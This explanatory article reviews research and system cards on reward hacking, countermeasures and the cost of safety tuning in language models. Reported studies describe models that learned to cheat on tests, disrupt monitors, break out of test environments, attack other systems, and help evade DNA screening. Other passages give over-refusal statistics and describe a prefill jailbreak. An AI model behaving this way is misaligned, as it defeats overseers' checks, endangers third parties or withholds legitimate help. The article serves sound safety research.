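Misbehaviour spread beyond coding, but mostly in two of the tests, and two runs of the same model could differ by 26 points. Cheating may not explain all of it, because training on the documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned, before any reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model also became slightly more misaligned in a control run with the loopholes closed.

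Earlier safety training didn't reliably prevent the problem. OpenAI had safety-trained the GPT-OSS models before releasing them, but the smaller one still learned to cheat and to disrupt monitors. The larger one's misaligned behaviour increased only minimally when it learned about the loopholes from the prompt.

### How far does the misbehaviour spread?

Later studies disagree about how general the effect is. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a varied set of coding tasks with loopholes. Both models learned to cheat and kept cheating on new tasks with a different structure, but neither became severely misaligned. In a comment on Yudelson and Ivanov's post, OpenAI researchers reported a similar result with their own model, whose reasoning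 never took on the persona of a malicious character when it misbehaved.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment at Anthropic, may help explain the disagreement. The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's training environments with known loopholes. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems to steal the answers. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when a grader seemed to reward this. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

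However, the model seemed well aligned in tests that had no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for this kind of pattern, where a model's behaviour depends on what it expects a grader to reward. If models learn this instead of a general tendency to do harm, a test without an obvious grader could easily miss it.

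Qi, Wright and colleagues chose the environments because models could cheat in them, so their model isn't typical of released models. They describe it as a plausible result of training without Anthropic's usual efforts to prevent and detect cheating.

### Countermeasures

One proposed remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that cheating is acceptable. A model that cheats against the rules may learn to break rules in general, and the permission is meant to ensure that it learns only to follow its instructions.

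The results are mixed. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that cheated with such a prompt scored about as well on misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues tried six prompts on the smaller Olmo model, and in their two most sensitive tests it misbehaved most often with inoculation prompts. *Shallow Beliefs* also tested whether training documents could have the same effect as the prompt. The model came to say that cheating is compatible with being aligned, even when challenged in a debate, but it still became misaligned.

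A stronger KL penalty isn't a dependable remedy either. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with a penalty of 0.02 still cheated, but its chain of thought more often described an honest attempt at the problem. The model was also less misaligned in other tests. They based this on a few runs and don't claim the penalty caused the difference. If it did, it would make cheating harder to detect by reading the model's reasoning.

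Another approach is to penalize cheating. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares penalties for detected cheating with inoculation prompting on a 4-billion-parameter model. The best methods performed about as well as training in an environment without the loophole. A penalty works only if the cheating can be detected, which is easiest when the environment records what the model did.

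*Shortcuts and Boundaries* gives the most detailed results for a penalty of this kind. Its agents had to complete tasks without exceeding a limit, such as a maximum number of requests to an outside service. A program checked the record of each attempt and subtracted 1 from the reward if the agent had broken a rule. In principle, the penalty has to be larger than the advantage of breaking the rule:

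$$\lambda > V_{\text{violating}} - V_{\text{compliant}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty, and the two values are the highest rewards an agent can earn with and without a violation. If these rewards are 1.0 and 0.7, any penalty above 0.3 makes obeying the rule the better strategy.

| | Before training | Reward for the task only | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
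| Work done when the limit was raised (maximum 1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The penalty kept most of the gain in capability and made violations less common than before training. On new tasks in which the rules for approving work changed partway through, agents trained with the penalty completed 89.1% within the rules, compared with 53.1% for agents trained only on the task. Adding the penalty after a model had learned to break the rules repaired only part of the damage.

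This check is verifiable in the strict sense, unlike a language model's judgment of safety. But it works only for rules that a program can test against a record, and few harmful requests can be judged that way.

### Why cheating limits the claim about RLVR

Cho and colleagues' result that RLVR leaves safety unchanged holds only if success on the task is independent of safety. A loophole that rewards bad behaviour breaks this condition. Their main experiments used maths problems with known answers, which offer few chances to cheat, so their results don't show what happens when there are many.

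Loopholes are common in the coding and agent tasks that developers now use. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, reports that current agents often cheat on the automated tests that check their work, sometimes after being told not to.

Agents can learn to exploit loopholes even when most of their training tasks don't contain them. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, when a quarter of the tasks rewarded breaking a limit, agents broke it profitably in 18.8% of attempts at one stage of training, compared with 81.3% when all the tasks rewarded it. But after 128 updates, the rate in the one-quarter group had reached 97.9%. A safety test early in training would have greatly underestimated the final risk.

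The usual safety tests may also miss harm from reward hacking. Cho and colleagues measured answers to harmful questions, but much of the damage from reward hacking appears when an agent has tools, a goal and something to gain by breaking a rule. A model could learn to attack a computer system to pass a test while its rate of harmful answers on HarmBench stays the same. To support a broader claim that RLVR preserves safety, researchers would need to test the same model on both harmful questions and agent tasks, and repeat the training with the loopholes closed.

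## What the record of deployed models shows

Companies that release language models publish some of their own safety tests in system cards or model cards, the reports that accompany a release. Most of the controlled experiments used small open models, while these cards cover the systems people use. In the cards from 2026, newer models are mostly safer than the ones they replaced, but some also refuse more harmless requests. The cards provide much less evidence about the safety tax, because a new model usually differs from the old one in its data and capability training as well as its safety tuning.

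### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI changed its safety training twice before its current models, and the changes affect what its system cards measure. In December 2024 it introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches reasoning models the text of OpenAI's safety policies so that they can recall the relevant rule in their chain of thought and apply it before answering. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) generated examples with the policy in the prompt, then removed it before supervised fine-tuning so that the model had to remember it. They then used reinforcement learning with a judge model that could read the policy. They reported that this made models better at resisting jailbreaks and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

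Safe-completion training, from August 2025, kept the reasoning about policies but changed what the model is rewarded for. Under refusal training, a model refuses requests it judges harmful and answers the rest in full. This works badly for dual-use requests, where the same information can be used safely or to cause harm. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes a reward that depends on the answer instead. It penalises unsafe answers by the severity of the harm and rewards helpfulness, including indirect help such as suggesting a safe alternative.

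A simple reward of this kind multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score. Suppose a user asks which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. With invented scores, three possible answers compare as follows:

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gives quantities and a method for making the gas | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Names the products to keep apart and explains what to do after an accident | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

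The third answer wins easily, although a model trained only to comply or refuse might never give it.

OpenAI compared safe completions with refusal training in controlled experiments and in released products, using GPT-5 for safe completions and o3 for refusal training. The models trained on safe completions were safer on dual-use prompts and substantially more helpful, and their mistakes were less severe. The controlled experiments are the better evidence, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in much more than their safety training. Both comparisons concern helpfulness, so they don't show whether safe completions reduce the loss of reasoning ability that safety training can cause.

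Partial help can also be risky. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, describes a task in which an agent tries to get dangerous DNA past suppliers' screening. An early version of the model, tested without the separate classifiers that normally block such requests, refused only 2.1% of them. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping with the evasion. SecureBio points out that a user could apply the same help to a harmful sequence. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

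### Successive OpenAI models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives safety and over-refusal rates for six models on one set of biology tests. The table converts the card's scores into failure rates, so lower is better in every column. Sol and Luna are cheaper models than Astra.

| Model | Unsafe answers, severe requests | Unsafe answers, dual-use requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
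| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 4.2% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.4% | 7.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.5% | 3.8% | 4.2% |

From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, over-refusal fell sharply while unsafe answers stayed level or rose slightly. From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6, unsafe answers became much rarer, but over-refusal rose again. All three GPT-6 models still do better than GPT-5.5 Thinking in every column, so OpenAI reduced both unsafe answers and over-refusal on these tests over two generations, even though each step looks like a tradeoff.

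SecureBio found a similar change when it tested GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless biology requests, up from 1%.

According to OpenAI's own figures, Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 in biology but also refused more harmless requests. This fits poorly with the card's summary, which calls Astra a Pareto improvement, meaning that it handles harmful requests better without refusing more harmless ones. OpenAI bases that description on a chart of its general safety tests, and it may well be true for those tests.

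The largest improvements are in resistance to jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 5.8% of the attacks in a set on high-risk biology, and GPT-6 Astra withstood 97.3%. However, OpenAI built this set from attacks designed to beat its earlier models. A newer model may do much better on such attacks even if it is no more robust overall, because its weaknesses are different. This difference can't explain all of Astra's gain, because half of the attacks came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training. But the gap between the old and new models is probably smaller on attacks chosen without regard to either.

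OpenAI also warns that some of GPT-6 Luna's high jailbreak scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse, including when requests are legitimate.

### When the tests change

OpenAI advises against comparing figures from different models' cards to build a longer history, because its policies, graders and test sets keep changing. Its main safety benchmark now consists of difficult conversations from real use, chosen because existing models handled them badly. OpenAI introduced it when newer models were getting nearly perfect scores on the older tests. Scores could therefore fall from one card to the next because the questions became harder.

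A model's name may refer to more than one version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* distinguishes the July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were in use at the same time in different products. The GPT-6 Astra card says its figures for earlier models may come from later versions than those OpenAI first released. Comparisons within one table are more reliable than comparisons between cards, since OpenAI at least ran those models on the same test.

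Capability scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-6 Sol scored 53.2 on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, compared with 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the drop to GPT-6 Sol's answers being about 45% shorter and leaving out details that earned points. That may be right, but GPT-6 Sol was also more cautious about biology, and a comparison of two finished models can't rule out that safety tuning contributed to the drop.

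### Anthropic, Google and blocked requests

According to Anthropic's cards, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in the company's coding product much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but it also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. If both reports are accurate, greater safety doesn't have to bring more over-refusal, though the two results come from different tests.

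A model can also do well on safety overall and still get worse in particular areas. In its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic found very low over-refusal and safety similar to that of its earlier models, but some worse responses to users talking about suicide and self-harm. It largely addressed these by changing the system prompt in its chat product, which does not change the model's weights.

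Google's cards can be harder to use for this purpose. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which predates Gemini 4, gives safety results as changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro. On the main text test, the change was 0.10 percentage points, which is hard to interpret without the earlier model's rate. The card also describes unjustified refusals as low.

Some of the refusals that users see come from classifiers rather than the model. Classifiers are separate systems that watch for dangerous content, and they can block a request without any change to the model's weights. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of their shared system card, explains that the two are the same model, except that Fable has classifiers added. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers will block some harmless uses, because it wanted a wide safety margin for a model with strong hacking skills, but says they block fewer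 than Fable 5's did at launch.

This helps explain why outside testers' impression of Fable 5 differed so much from its card, which reports low over-refusal. Anthropic's finding covers topics such as its usage policy and user wellbeing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by Vals AI. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, it refused about 35%, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over.

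The testers then had to decide how to score these tasks. Suppose Fable answers 65 of 100 tasks and gets 52 of them right, and the older model gets 21 of the other 35 right. There are three defensible scores:

- 80%, counting only the tasks that Fable answered (52 of 65)
- 73%, counting the older model's answers as well
- 52%, counting every refusal as a failure

Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that used the older model's answers and one that counted refusals as failures. The lowest of the three scores is 28 points below an unblocked model's, but none of that difference comes from lost ability. Still, the low score may be the most realistic one for a biologist whose requests are blocked.

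### Rankings of many models

In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (January 2026), Li, Zhen and colleagues at Huawei tested 32 open models and eight commercial ones. They ranked the open models by how often attacks on them succeeded, averaged over five sets of prompts. The three safest, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, were all reasoning models. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps a model catch and correct an unsafe response.

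They also found that DeepSeek's distilled models were consistently less safe than the models they came from, and argue that distillation and other later training can weaken safety unless developers make safety an explicit goal. This agrees with the comparisons of released research models, where the clearest losses followed training on another model's chains of thought. But the distilled models are also reasoning models, and they were among the least safe in the study, so the ability to reason can't alone explain why the top three were safe. Those three come from only two developers, OpenAI and Alibaba, and may have had better safety tuning. Yan and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models with the weights held fixed and found that switching thinking on made all four less safe.

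Li and colleagues based the ranking on whichever chain-of-thought attack worked best for each set of prompts, so it measures resistance to these attacks rather than ordinary refusals. The most powerful attack writes the start of the model's reply as if it had already agreed to help. This raised the success rate against Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct from 0.6% to 96.5%. The model's family ranks among the three most vulnerable, although the model can refuse almost everything when nobody tampers with its reply. After testing the commercial models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers warned against services that let users write the start of a reply.

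Over-refusal played no part in the ranking. The judge model could also identify refusals, but the researchers used only its verdicts on safety.

### Why correlations can't measure the safety tax

Suppose the safest models in such a ranking also turned out to be the most capable. It would be natural to conclude that safety tuning costs nothing, but the conclusion wouldn't follow. Here are three invented developers, each of which safety-tunes one model:

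| Developer | Maths score, before → after | Harmful-answer rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 65 → 60 | 50% → 30% |
| B | 80 → 75 | 45% → 15% |
| C | 95 → 90 | 40% → 5% |

Among the finished models, those with higher maths scores give fewer harmful answers, even though safety tuning lowered each developer's score by 5 points. This correlation arises because developer C has more money and skill for both capability and safety training. Outsiders usually see only the finished models, so they can't calculate the drop. A negative correlation would be just as hard to interpret, because some developers may focus on capability and neglect safety.

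In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined many models' results on standard benchmarks into one capability score, then checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, including popular tests of truthfulness and moral judgement. On tests of dangerous knowledge, more capable models tended to look less safe. The researchers worried that a company could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, and they recommended safety tests that are less tied to general capability.

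The models in that study are now old, but whether safety seems to rise or fall with capability still depends partly on what a test counts as safety. Knowledge raises a model's safety score on a test of truthfulness and lowers it on a test of dangerous knowledge. Neither test measures what a model lost when its developer trained it to refuse.

### Removing a dangerous skill on purpose

Developers sometimes reduce a model's abilities on purpose, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data before it released the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) says the company measured how well the model could write working exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, and deliberately reduced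 that ability.

Moonshot didn't teach the model to refuse, so this isn't safety tuning in the usual sense. Developers who release a model's weights have a good reason to go further than refusals. Anyone with the weights can continue the training, and Qi and colleagues showed that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Teaching a model a skill it never learned should take more work. But leaving the skill out also takes it away from people who defend computer systems. Because GPT-6 Sol runs on OpenAI's own servers, OpenAI can offer vetted security researchers a version that refuses less.

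A lower score on a hacking test shouldn't count as a safety tax, since lowering it was the purpose. Suppose the removal cut that score by 10 points and left nine ordinary benchmarks unchanged. Researchers who averaged all ten would report a tax of 1 point, even though the model had lost nothing else. They need to measure side effects separately, for example by testing whether the model also became worse at fixing ordinary bugs.

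Moonshot's other results don't answer that question. By Maier's account, most of the launch announcement lists benchmark gains, including a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. But the new model also had substantially more reinforcement learning than Kimi K3, and the extra training could have raised its coding score by more than the missing data lowered it. To find a side effect, Moonshot would have to compare ordinary coding scores for two versions of the model, trained identically except that only one saw the cyberattack material.

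### The missing comparison

Developers rarely publish ordinary benchmark scores for the same model with and without safety tuning, though they have suitable models. Two of the biology scores in the GPT-6 Astra card come from a "helpful-only" version, which developers make to test what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. For those tests, OpenAI reports only the score closest to its danger threshold, so readers can't compare the two versions.

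SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra built from the same checkpoint, including an unreleased one without biological safeguards and others with full protection. Four versions scored between about 59% and 62% on a test of practical virology knowledge, on which human experts scored 21.6%. The safeguards therefore seem to have had little effect on the model's virology knowledge.

That comparison leaves out most of the safety tax. The scores exclude refused questions, so if one version refused more of the hard ones, its score could be too high. The unprotected version lacked only biological safeguards and may have kept the rest of its safety tuning. SecureBio tested for dangerous knowledge, which is a poor guide to whether a model got worse at mathematics, coding or long tasks.
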